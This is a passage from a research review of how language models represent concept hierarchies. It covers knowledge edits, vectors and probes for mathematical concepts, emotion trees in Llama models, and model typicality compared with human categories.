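The edits also change the level above the parent, but often without changing the parent itself, which would not happen if the model inferred the higher level from a new parent. When the new country was on another continent, the continent changed about twice as often as the country did. For at least a third of the places, then, the model switched to the new continent but still ranked the original country above the new one. The gap was even wider for people. Edits to a more distant occupation changed the broad category in 71% of cases and the occupation itself in 4%, although this test had only 28 people. A plausible reason is that the vector for France contains a component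 common to European countries, which is enough to change the continent but not to single out France. Nava and Wyart's theory would suggest this, since broad distinctions are the strongest in the co-occurrence statistics.

The high figures for unchanged ancestors need some caution, because an edit that does nothing also leaves ancestors unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer was the same before and after the edit in 86% of the failed changes.

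Averaged over all domains and ancestor levels, the required changes succeeded in 45% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B, 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, 41% in Qwen3 8B and 30% in Qwen3 14B. The models were tested on different examples, so small differences mean little. Input averaging again reverses the order of the Qwen models, with 20% for the 8B model and 26% for the 14B model.

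## Mathematical concepts in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters

Gangloff used mathematical definitions to test concept vectors in two of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Every abelian group is a group by definition, whereas the region Tokyo belongs to depends on the list of regions one uses. A group is, roughly, a set whose elements combine in a way that one can always undo, such as the integers under addition. It is abelian if the order doesn't matter, as with 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other, and they were no better in the larger model. A trained probe detected a similar one-way relation, much more accurately in the larger model.

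### The concepts and their vectors

Gangloff chose 201 concepts, of which 101 are structures, such as group, ring and tree. The others are 35 proof techniques, 24 constructions, 18 specific objects such as the integers, 14 properties and 9 theorems. The inclusion graph links each structure to its direct generalisations, meaning those that don't already follow from other links. The graph isn't a tree, because 22 structures have several parents. A field, for example, is both an integral domain and a division ring.

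Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. It was instructed to use the concept without naming it, but 38% of the texts named it. Gangloff took the activations at the last token of each text and computed a concept vector v(c), the concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts.

Subtracting the average over all concepts matters because all the texts are about mathematics. When Gangloff instead subtracted the activations for generic mathematical texts, the vectors of two concepts had an average cosine of about 0.7, whatever the concepts were. Subtracting the average reduced this to about 0.

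### Containment and directionality

Both tests of inclusion use the ratio

r(c → c′) = v(c) · v(c′) / v(c′) · v(c′)

It is 1 if texts about c lie as far along the vector for c′ as texts about c′ do, and 0 if they lie no further than the average text. (In the denominator, Gangloff leaves each text out of the vector it is compared with.)

Suppose the vector for "group" is (2, 0) and the vector for "abelian group" is (2, 1). Their inner product is 4, so

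- r(abelian group → group) = 4/4 = 1
- r(group → abelian group) = 4/5 = 0.8

Directionality is the share of such pairs in which the first ratio is larger. The first ratio should be larger because a text about abelian groups is also about groups, but a text about groups usually isn't about abelian ones. Containment means that the first ratio should also be larger than the ratio between two structures when neither includes the other. Gangloff compares only pairs that are the same distance apart in the graph, and at least three links apart, to avoid mistaking closeness for inclusion. The containment AUC is the share of comparisons in which the true ancestor has the larger ratio.

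When the inner product is positive, the result of the directionality test depends only on which vector is longer, because the inner product is the same in both ratios. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the child's vector is longer, as in the example. The test would miss any encoding of the direction of inclusion that doesn't affect these lengths.

The table shows the results at layer 16, with 95% intervals where the study gives them. Chance is 0.5 in every row.

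| Concept vector test | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about a concept against all other texts | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Parents against unrelated structures at any distance | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Containment | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) |
| Directionality | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) |

The vectors easily distinguish a parent from a structure elsewhere in the graph, but they don't reliably distinguish ancestors from other structures at the same distance. But the intervals are wide, so a modest effect is still possible. In the smaller model, ancestors three links away had an average ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for unrelated structures, and the gap was slightly larger at four and five links.

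The two models were also compared at different relative depths. Layer 16 is more than halfway through the smaller, 28-layer model but only a quarter of the way through the larger, 64-layer one. Gangloff also tested layers 12 and 20, which are still in the first third of the larger model. The similarities between concept vectors barely change after about a quarter of the depth, so later layers would probably give similar results.

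The artificial texts don't seem to be the problem. With texts from Wikipedia, for 26 of the concepts, containment was 0.50–0.54 and directionality 0.49–0.60.

### Closeness from word counts

The ratio falls steadily with distance, averaging 0.72–0.85 between a structure and its parent and 0.52–0.59 between a structure and an ancestor two links away. To check whether this requires a language model, Gangloff built the same vectors from word counts. This meant listing each text's words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and compressing the list to 512 numbers with a standard method.

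These vectors showed the same decline with distance and also scored near chance on containment (0.50) and directionality (0.47). When Gangloff removed the part of the models' ratios that word counts could predict, the remainder no longer declined with distance. This fits Nava and Wyart's theory, in which closeness comes from co-occurrence, and two words co-occur equally often whichever one comes first.

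Word counts were also better at recognising which concept a text was about, with an AUC of 0.98. The comparison slightly favours word counts, because they cover the whole text while the concept vector uses only the last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the models' AUC to 0.95–0.97. However, averaging the input vectors before any layer had processed them gave 0.90, so most of that performance comes from vocabulary.

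The vectors also don't combine the way definitions do. Requiring inverses turns a monoid into a group and a ring into a division ring, so one might expect both changes to shift the vector in a similar direction. But shifts for the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.17 using word counts.

### Why the orthogonality test failed

Park and colleagues predicted that child − parent is at right angles to parent, which would make r(child → parent) equal to 1. Gangloff tested this on 32 structures using Park and colleagues' method of estimating vectors, including the whitening step. The cosine between child − parent and parent was about −0.67 in both models instead of the predicted 0. With an unrelated concept in place of the parent, it was −0.70.

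The two values are so close because both pairs of vectors are almost perpendicular. For a child and a parent of equal length whose cosine is ρ,

cos(child − parent, parent) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

Two perpendicular vectors have ρ = 0, which gives −0.71. A value of −0.67 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.10, and −0.70 to about 0.02. The parent is therefore slightly more similar to the child than an unrelated concept is, but far less similar than the theory requires.

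Much of the difference probably arises because parent and child concepts shared words in Park and colleagues' tests on Gemma. Gangloff's data lacks this overlap because each concept has its own texts.

Noise may also contribute. After whitening, the average of 90 random texts in the smaller model's 3,584 dimensions has a length of about √(3,584/90), or 6.3 standard deviations. The noise from two separate sets of texts points in nearly perpendicular directions, which would push the cosine towards −0.71 even for closely related concepts. Adding the child's texts to the parent's would test the effect of the overlap, and using more texts per concept would test the effect of noise.

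### A probe that improves with size

Gangloff also tested a related one-way relation, whether a particular object belongs to a structure. The most informative cases are near misses, where the object belongs to the structure's parent but not to the structure. For example, the symmetric group S₃ consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. It is a group but not an abelian one, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

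Gangloff gave the models statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" and "S₃ is not an abelian group", and used a linear probe to classify them as true or false from the last token's activation. He tested the probe on each structure after training it only on statements about other structures. On near misses and true members, its AUC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. Gangloff also picked six pairs of objects, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group", and compared matching statements about them. The probe was right in 66 to 68 of 72 comparisons in the smaller model and in all 72 in the larger one.

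Word counts can't explain this, since a probe trained on them reached at most 0.58. A probe given information about only the object scored below chance, so the original probe must combine information about the object and the structure.

On the same statements, the concept vector for the structure separated members from near misses with an AUC of only 0.50–0.52 in the smaller model and 0.47–0.55 in the larger one, at every layer. It gave nearly the same score to "ℤ is a field" and "ℤ is not a field", where ℤ stands for the integers. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers did. Gangloff attributes this to S₃ being the standard first example of a group that isn't abelian, so texts about it tend to discuss whether order matters. The concept vector thus detects a topic, which S₃ shares with abelian groups.

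The probe has an advantage because it trains on statements labelled true or false. It can also correct for how much activations vary within each class, which a difference between averages does not. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction for detecting either concept corrected for this variation, while the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference. Some gap between a probe and a concept vector is therefore normal, but this doesn't explain why only the probe improved with size.

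Other studies also find that true statements are easier to detect in larger models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish facts from false versions, such as one that gives the wrong military branch for someone who served in the army. The error (1 − AUC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, or about 14% per doubling in size.

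At that rate, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters would reduce an error of 0.15 to about 0.11, but the error of Gangloff's probe fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Even the fastest rate that Wu and Wei found in any model family, 24% per doubling, would reduce the error to about 0.08. Size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two DeepSeek models also started from different base models, although the smaller one's specialisation in mathematics should have helped it on this test. The test is also small, as its 264 near-miss statements come from only about 22 pairs of an object and a structure, each in six phrasings with and without "not".

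Differences in training can matter as much as size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. Of six topics, the probes did better than chance on none in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.

The evidence that larger models better represent the direction of "is a kind of" is weaker for WordNet. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise the relation between two words. For pairs that go from a narrower word to a broader one, the best accuracy was 0.54 in Pythia 70M, 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B. These models differ in much more than size, and a probe could do well just by learning which words are general. Cao and colleagues measured direction differently,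 on a scale where 0 is chance, and none of their four models scored above 0.18.

### Other texts and token positions

A difference between averages can capture membership in a structure if it uses different texts. Gangloff gave the models questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and took the activation at the last token of the object's name. The model hasn't yet received the structure's name at that point, so the activation reflects only what the model has computed about S₃. The new vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for objects that don't.

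On objects left out of the averages, this vector separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.84–0.87 in the smaller model and 0.82–0.89 in the larger one. The standard concept vector scored about 0.5 on the same task. The new vector also worked on texts that discuss the objects without naming a structure, with AUCs of 0.85–0.89 in the smaller model and 0.73–0.89 in the larger one. But on those texts it got at most two of the six minimal contrasts right.

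The better vector doesn't improve with model size either. Its training examples include non-members, unlike the standard vector's, so comparing the two doesn't show which change helped most. Gangloff suggests varying the texts, the token position and the subtracted average separately. Repeating the containment and directionality tests with the new vectors would also be useful, because detecting that S₃ isn't abelian is not the same as detecting that every abelian group is a group.

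### Steering towards a concept's name

Gangloff also added concept vectors to the activations and ranked all tokens by how much more likely they became. The table shows the median rank of the first token of the concept's name, over two steering strengths.

| Concepts | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, with a common word as name ("ring") | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |
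| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |

The names of mathematical concepts ranked about ten times lower in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the names of emotions ranked higher. Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000, so in the larger model most vectors for mathematical concepts promoted their own names little better than chance.

Adding these vectors has little effect on the probability of the name because they are almost perpendicular to the direction that most increases it. The median cosine was about 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, so a concept vector would need to be 50 to 100 times stronger to have the same effect as a vector in that direction. The text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths.

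By another measure, the larger model was easier to steer. Gangloff had the models write with a concept vector added, then reread the text without it. Their representation of the text had shifted along the vector in the intended direction for 36 of 53 concepts in the smaller model and 48 in the larger one. But a separate model used as a judge didn't find the texts to be more about the concept, so this mostly shows that adding the vector changes a measurement made with the same vector.

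The choice of layer could also produce a false trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the apparent effect of model size on steering depended on the layer and strength they chose. When they used held-out concepts to select both separately for each model, they found no significant trend across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Steering worked best at about 80% of the depth of all five models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared many layers and found that steering had the same peak effect in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

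Gangloff steered both models at about 56% of their depth, which may be too early for mathematical names. In the larger model, the cosine identified the right name among 12 candidates for 19% of the less common mathematical terms at layer 40 and for 64% at layer 60. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering works best at layers where the unembedding vectors can already decode the answer from the activation, which are usually late layers. Billa also found that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but rose no further at 6.9 billion. Steering the two DeepSeek models at later layers might therefore shrink or reverse the difference in name ranks.

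## Emotion hierarchies in Llama models up to 405 billion parameters

Collecting answers from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is much easier than reading its activations. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Okawa and colleagues (2025) built trees of emotion words from the answers of four models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The trees became larger and deeper with model size. Some of that growth could come from how confidently a model answers, and studies of internal emotion vectors have found much less change with size.

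### From next-word probabilities to a tree

The researchers had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences that express a wide range of emotions. After each sentence they added "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded how much probability the tested model gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word. They kept the 100 most likely emotions for each sentence. The result is a table Y with one row per sentence and one column per emotion, from which they computed

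C = YᵀY

The entry C(a, b) is the probability of emotion a times the probability of emotion b, summed over all sentences. It is large when the same sentences make both words likely. If S(a) is the sum of row a of C, then emotion a becomes a child of emotion b when

C(a, b) / S(a) > t and C(a, b) / S(b) < C(a, b) / S(a)

The first condition requires b to be likely where a is likely, with t as the threshold. The second requires the reverse to hold less strongly.

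Here is an invented example with three sentences and three emotions:

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her visa came through and she leaves in June. | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The twins shrieked with laughter. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| He packed away his father's coats. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For optimism and joy, C is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.33. The row sums are 0.5 for optimism and 1.5 for joy, so

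- C(optimism, joy) / S(optimism) = 0.33 / 0.5 = 0.66
- C(optimism, joy) / S(joy) = 0.33 / 1.5 = 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, optimism is a child of joy.

The two fractions have the same numerator, so the second condition only compares the row sums. Because the probabilities for each sentence add up to 1, a word's row sum is the total probability that the model gave it across all sentences. The parent is therefore always the word with the higher total. A word's total may be high because its meaning is broad or because the word is common. "Gladness" means nearly the same as "joy", yet it can become a child of "joy" if the model gives the more familiar word a higher total probability. Gangloff's directionality test had a similar weakness, since its result depended only on which vector was longer.

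### Trees at four sizes

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no meaningful tree. The trees from Llama 3.1 grew more complex from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured complexity by total path length, which is the sum of the depths of all words in the tree, and by average depth. Both increased with model size across the thresholds they tried.

The three Llama models allow a cleaner comparison across sizes than most, because Meta trained them all on about 15 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer. Width and depth still increase together, from 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers in the smallest model to 16,384 dimensions and 126 layers in the largest. GPT-2 is much older and was trained on far less data, so its lack of an emotion hierarchy is weak evidence about the effect of size.

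The researchers also tried the method on wine aromas. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each of 126 aroma words, and the tree from Llama 3.1 405B grouped the words much as a standard aroma wheel does. This suggests that the method works beyond emotions. They tested only the largest model, though, so the results don't show how the aroma hierarchy changes with model size.

### Why a tree can grow without better organisation

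Total path length rises with the number of words in a tree, even if the number of levels stays the same. A parent with ten children has a total path length of 10, and a parent with thirty children has one of 30. Average depth is about the same for both trees, so its increase across the Llama models is better evidence of added levels. However, a chain of near-synonyms, ordered by how likely the model is to use them, would also add depth.

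Zhao and colleagues support their measures with a test in which Llama 3.1 405B answered as 26 different personas, such as a person with a low income. Personas whose trees had a longer total path length recognised emotions more accurately (r = 0.84). The correlation with average depth was only 0.48, which suggests that much of the relationship with path length comes from the number of words in the tree.

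In the same test, the tree changed with the persona the model adopted, even though the model's parameters stayed fixed. Most persona trees had about 100 links. The trees for a man and a woman differed in 12 links, and those for a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old differed in 69. According to the project's page on Physics of AI, the tree also shrank considerably when the model answered as a person with autism. Tree size therefore doesn't measure a fixed amount of organisation stored in the model.

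A model's confidence also affects which links appear. Suppose a less confident model gives joy and optimism only 40% of their earlier probabilities and spreads the rest over other emotion words. The ratio between the two probabilities stays the same in every sentence, but the first fraction falls from 0.66 to 0.26 and the link disappears. Larger models usually predict text with more confidence, so they could pass the threshold more often without having learned any new relation between emotions.

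Repeating the comparison at other thresholds doesn't solve this problem, because at any shared threshold the less confident model's tree has fewer links. A fairer test would adjust the models' probabilities until they were equally confident on average, or choose a threshold for each model that gave every tree the same number of links. Researchers could then compare the trees' depth and how many of their links were correct.

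Too much precision also removes links. If a model gave optimism a probability of 0.95 and joy 0.05 in the first sentence, then gave joy a probability of 1 in the second, the fraction would be only 0.05. A model that always gave the exact emotion a probability of 1 would have no links at all. Llama 3.1 405B is far less precise. On 2,700 longer scenarios, it chose the intended word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time, but it chose a word from the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Many of its errors must therefore be substitutions within a group, which can produce links. Some of these substitutions are hardly errors, since many of the 135 words are near-synonyms.

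Three Llama sizes are also weak evidence of a trend, since three scores would be in increasing order one time in six even if size had no effect. Resampling the 5,000 sentences would show whether the differences between scores exceed the noise from the choice of sentences, but it would not remove the effect of confidence.

### Agreement with the human emotion wheel

The 135 words come from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues, who arranged them in a hierarchy under love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. Zhao and colleagues compared the Llama trees with a wheel based on that hierarchy. They checked whether emotions in the same cluster of a tree are close together on the wheel. They also compared the number of links between two emotions in a tree with the distance between them on the wheel.

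| Correlation with the wheel | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different cluster | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Number of links | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Agreement peaks at 70 billion parameters on both measures, so these figures support the researchers' description of larger models as better aligned with human psychology only up to that size. From 70 to 405 billion parameters, the tree became more complex while its agreement with the wheel fell. All six correlations are significant at p < 0.001, but the 135 words form 9,045 pairs, and if the pairs were independent, a correlation of only 0.035 would reach that level.

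A closer match with the wheel would not necessarily mean a more accurate hierarchy either, because psychologists disagree about whether emotions form a hierarchy. A rival account places them in a continuous space with two main dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Anger and excitement, for example, are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Others dispute whether the same emotion categories exist in every culture. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this debate and treat the hierarchy as one possible account. Their trees don't measure valence or arousal, so the trees can't show which account fits the models better.

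### Emotion vectors inside models

Zhao and colleagues also clustered the internal representations of the 135 emotions in all four models. The clusters had more levels in larger models but did not match the psychological groups. The researchers conclude that their output trees show more accurately what models understand about emotions. The mismatch could also mean that the raw representations contained too much unrelated information. Orhan and colleagues had that problem with Llama 2 13B, whose representations of nouns matched the WordNet tree only after projection.

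Studies from 2026 removed some of this unrelated information first. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the average activation on its stories and subtracting the overall average, as Gangloff did for mathematical concepts. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues. The resulting vectors formed sensible clusters, such as one with sadness, grief and melancholy. Their main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81), and the second with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66).

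A tree could explain the valence axis, since a first split between pleasant and unpleasant emotions would produce the strongest contrast in Nava and Wyart's theory. It explains arousal less easily, because nothing in a pure tree would make the split between excited and calm pleasant emotions match a split among unpleasant ones. The internal vectors therefore seem to combine categories with dimensions that apply across them.

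Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this structure and expected that even simple word vectors might have it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, largely confirmed that expectation for valence in Gemma 2 27B. Vectors built from the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, correlated with valence at 0.48. The correlation with arousal was 0.18 in the embeddings and rose to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the model.

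The closest internal check on the effect of size comes from Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), which covers Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These are the results for the base versions:

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in the same emotion family | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Correlation of the first axis with valence | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
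| Correlation of the second axis with arousal | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.668 |
| Variance on the first axis | 31.6% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| Directions that effectively share the variance | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

The similarities between emotions hardly changed with model size. On a scale where 1 means identical similarities, every pair of model sizes scored above 0.99. The rise in the correlation for arousal is uncertain, because reading the smallest model one layer later increases its correlation from 0.499 to 0.656.

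Larger models spread the variation over more directions, which is the clearest change with size. This would be expected if they represented more of the weaker distinctions, but Hollowell did not identify what the added directions encode. A simple classifier recognised the 171 emotions in new stories about equally well at every size. But Zhang and Zhong (2025), who used Reddit comments instead of stories, found that probes separated a few basic emotions better in larger Qwen3 and Llama models.

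The stories may account for some of the stability in Gemma, since all three models were given the same ones. Hollowell built emotion vectors from word counts alone, without a language model, using half of the story topics. These vectors picked out the same emotion in the other half about 88% of the time. Google also trained the models differently, using the outputs of a larger model for the two smaller ones and training the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch.

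Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found similar results with human-written text, using Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a linear classifier could separate their activations. The resulting map matched human valence and arousal ratings in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. They also found a valence–arousal layout in Llama 3 70B, but the results can't establish a trend with size because the models come from three different families.

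Small models also have emotion vectors that can be used to change their behaviour, as *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) showed in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. GPT-2's failure to produce a tree is therefore weak evidence that a model of its size lacks emotion concepts, since it might represent them and still answer the prompt poorly.

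None of these studies of model internals tests whether a model's representation of joy includes optimism. Researchers could test this by extracting emotion vectors from Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using the sentences from which Zhao and colleagues built their trees, and applying Gangloff's containment test.

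## Comparing model concepts with human categories and typicality

Psychologists have asked people how good an example of a category each item is, and these ratings allow a more direct comparison between models and people than an emotion wheel does. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared these ratings with the vectors of more than 40 language models. The models sorted items into roughly the same categories as people, but their vectors barely reflected which items people find typical, and larger models did little better. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a much closer match in Llama 3 70B, which Shani and colleagues also tested. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups extracted concepts from the model.

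### Categories in more than 40 language models

The human data come from three classic studies. Eleanor Rosch collected typicality ratings for 48 items in 1973 and for 552 items in 1975, and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg did so for 449 items in 1978. Together, the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit, birds and clothing.

The models have about 300 million to 72 billion parameters, except for a few smaller ones. Most are decoders, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones. A few are encoders, such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

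Shani and colleagues took each item's input vector, the fixed vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. They also put the item into a short sentence, such as "This is a robin.", and took its activation at every layer. If a name had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories.

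Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well the clusters match the categories. Mutual information is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about its human category. AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales the result:

AMI = (MI − chance MI) / (maximum MI − chance MI)

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Suppose people sort six items into birds (robin, owl, eagle) and furniture (chair, table, lamp), and a model puts the lamp with the birds. The mutual information is 0.46 bits, random groupings would average 0.18, and the maximum is 0.96 (the average information in the two groupings), so the AMI is 0.36. A single mistake lowers the AMI a lot in such a small set, so an AMI of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of items are in the right place.

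Every model matched human categories better than chance. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) was around 0.55 at each model's best layer, and BERT-large reached 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The best-layer scores showed no relation to how much computation a model uses per token.

The scores for input vectors are harder to trust. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45, but their detailed table lists only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and at most about 0.03 for Llama 3.1 70B. The table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so some columns may be mislabelled.

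Nava and Wyart's theory would predict a flat trend at the best layers, since categories as broad as furniture and birds should take little width or training to separate. Checkpoints of OLMo 7B support this, with AMI rising from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improving only slowly afterwards. A test of finer categories, such as songbirds and wading birds, might still show an effect of model size.

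Size did matter in other languages: larger models matched the human categories clearly better when the items were translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Shani and colleagues attribute this to the small share of non-English text in the training data, since larger models are more likely to have seen enough of it. Alternatively, larger models may learn more from the same few examples. Under either explanation, size seems to help most where data is scarce. Comparing sizes within a family such as Llama 3.1, whose models all trained on about the same amount of text, would help separate the two explanations.

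### Typicality

A model could group robins and penguins together as birds without representing the robin as the better example. To test this, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, then the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings. (The captions of their tables describe the cosine with the centre of the item's cluster instead.) These are some of the results for input vectors:

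| Model | 1973 set (48 items) | 1975 set (552 items) | 1978 set (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder, 63M | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large, 340M | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large, 355M | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
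| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most decoders scored below 0.15. BERT scored 0.28 and 0.25 on the two larger sets and 0.38 on the smallest. Shani and colleagues highlight the 0.38, but that set has only 48 items, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6.

The researchers conclude that encoders capture typicality better than decoders and that architecture matters more than size. The evidence that encoders do better is mixed. RoBERTa is an encoder trained much like BERT, yet its correlations are near zero. CLIP's text encoder, which has the highest score in the table, processes text from left to right like a decoder. It differs from Llama mainly in being trained to match captions with images.

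On the two larger sets, the Llama correlations rise from about 0.05 at 1 billion parameters to 0.16 at 70 billion. The rise is less than two standard errors on each set, assuming the scores are independent, so it could be noise. The Gemma 2 models show no steady trend between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

All of these correlations may be too low because of how the researchers combined the categories. Their significance thresholds are the ones for all items in a set together, which implies that they didn't compute a separate correlation for each category. But typicality only ranks items within a category. Suppose robin and penguin have cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with "bird", chair and rug have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with "furniture", and people give robin and chair a 7 and the other two a 4. The model has the right order within both categories, so each correlation is 1. Across all four items,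 the correlation drops to 0.45, only because the cosines with "bird" are higher than those with "furniture". Averaging the correlations within each category would avoid this.

### Whether cosines are a fair way to read a decoder

Word2vec scores higher on typicality than Llama 3.1 70B, a much newer and larger model, most likely because its training directly increases the inner products between vectors for words that occur together. CLIP's training similarly raises the cosine between the embeddings of a caption and its image. A decoder's training does not reward a high cosine between the input vectors for "robin" and "bird". Its later layers can compute the relation between the two words as long as their input vectors are distinguishable.

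Input vectors also represent an item less well when a tokenizer splits its name. If it cuts "penguin" into two pieces, the average of their input vectors may contain little about birds. Llama and Qwen models average 2.2 tokens per item, compared with 1.65 for BERT. Shani and colleagues found no relation between their results and the number of tokens, so splitting is probably not the main cause. The first Gemma models also average 1.65 tokens per item and still score close to zero on the 1978 set.

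At the later layer where Llama 3 70B best matched human categories, its typicality correlations were 0.02 and 0.05 on the two larger sets, even lower than for its input vectors. BERT's correlations also fell. Shani and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since a layer that places all birds close together to separate them from furniture leaves less room for differences among birds.

However, these low correlations come from unadjusted cosines. Typicality might become visible only after a fitted projection, as the WordNet tree did in Orhan and colleagues' plots of Llama 2 13B. Researchers could test this by fitting a linear map to the typicality ratings for some categories and evaluating it on the others. Until someone does, the correlations show only that typicality isn't visible in unadjusted cosines, not that large decoders don't represent it.

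### The claim that models compress more efficiently than people

Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models and people organise concepts for different purposes. In their view, models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They base this on a score for any grouping C of the items X, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is:

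I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here N is the number of items and n_c is the number in cluster c. Putting all the items in a single cluster gives a complexity of 0, and putting each item in its own cluster gives a complexity of log₂ N bits. The second term, D, measures distortion as the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its cluster. The researchers set the weight β to 1. For every number of clusters they tried, the clusters from the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories.

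The design of the comparison favours the models because it measures distortion as the average squared distance to the cluster centre, which is the quantity that k-means minimises. The human categories are scored on the same distances between the model's vectors, which the people who made the categories never saw.

Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 4 and dog at 5. The human and k-means groupings each have two clusters of two animals, so both have a complexity of 1 bit.

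| Grouping | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|
| Human: robin and penguin, bat and dog | 4 | 5 |
| k-means: robin and bat, penguin and dog | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The k-means grouping is far more "optimal", although it puts the bat with the robin and the penguin with the dog. In this example, the lower score reflects a mistake in the model's vectors. K-means would also beat the human categories on random vectors, so the result can't show that training made models compress more than people do.

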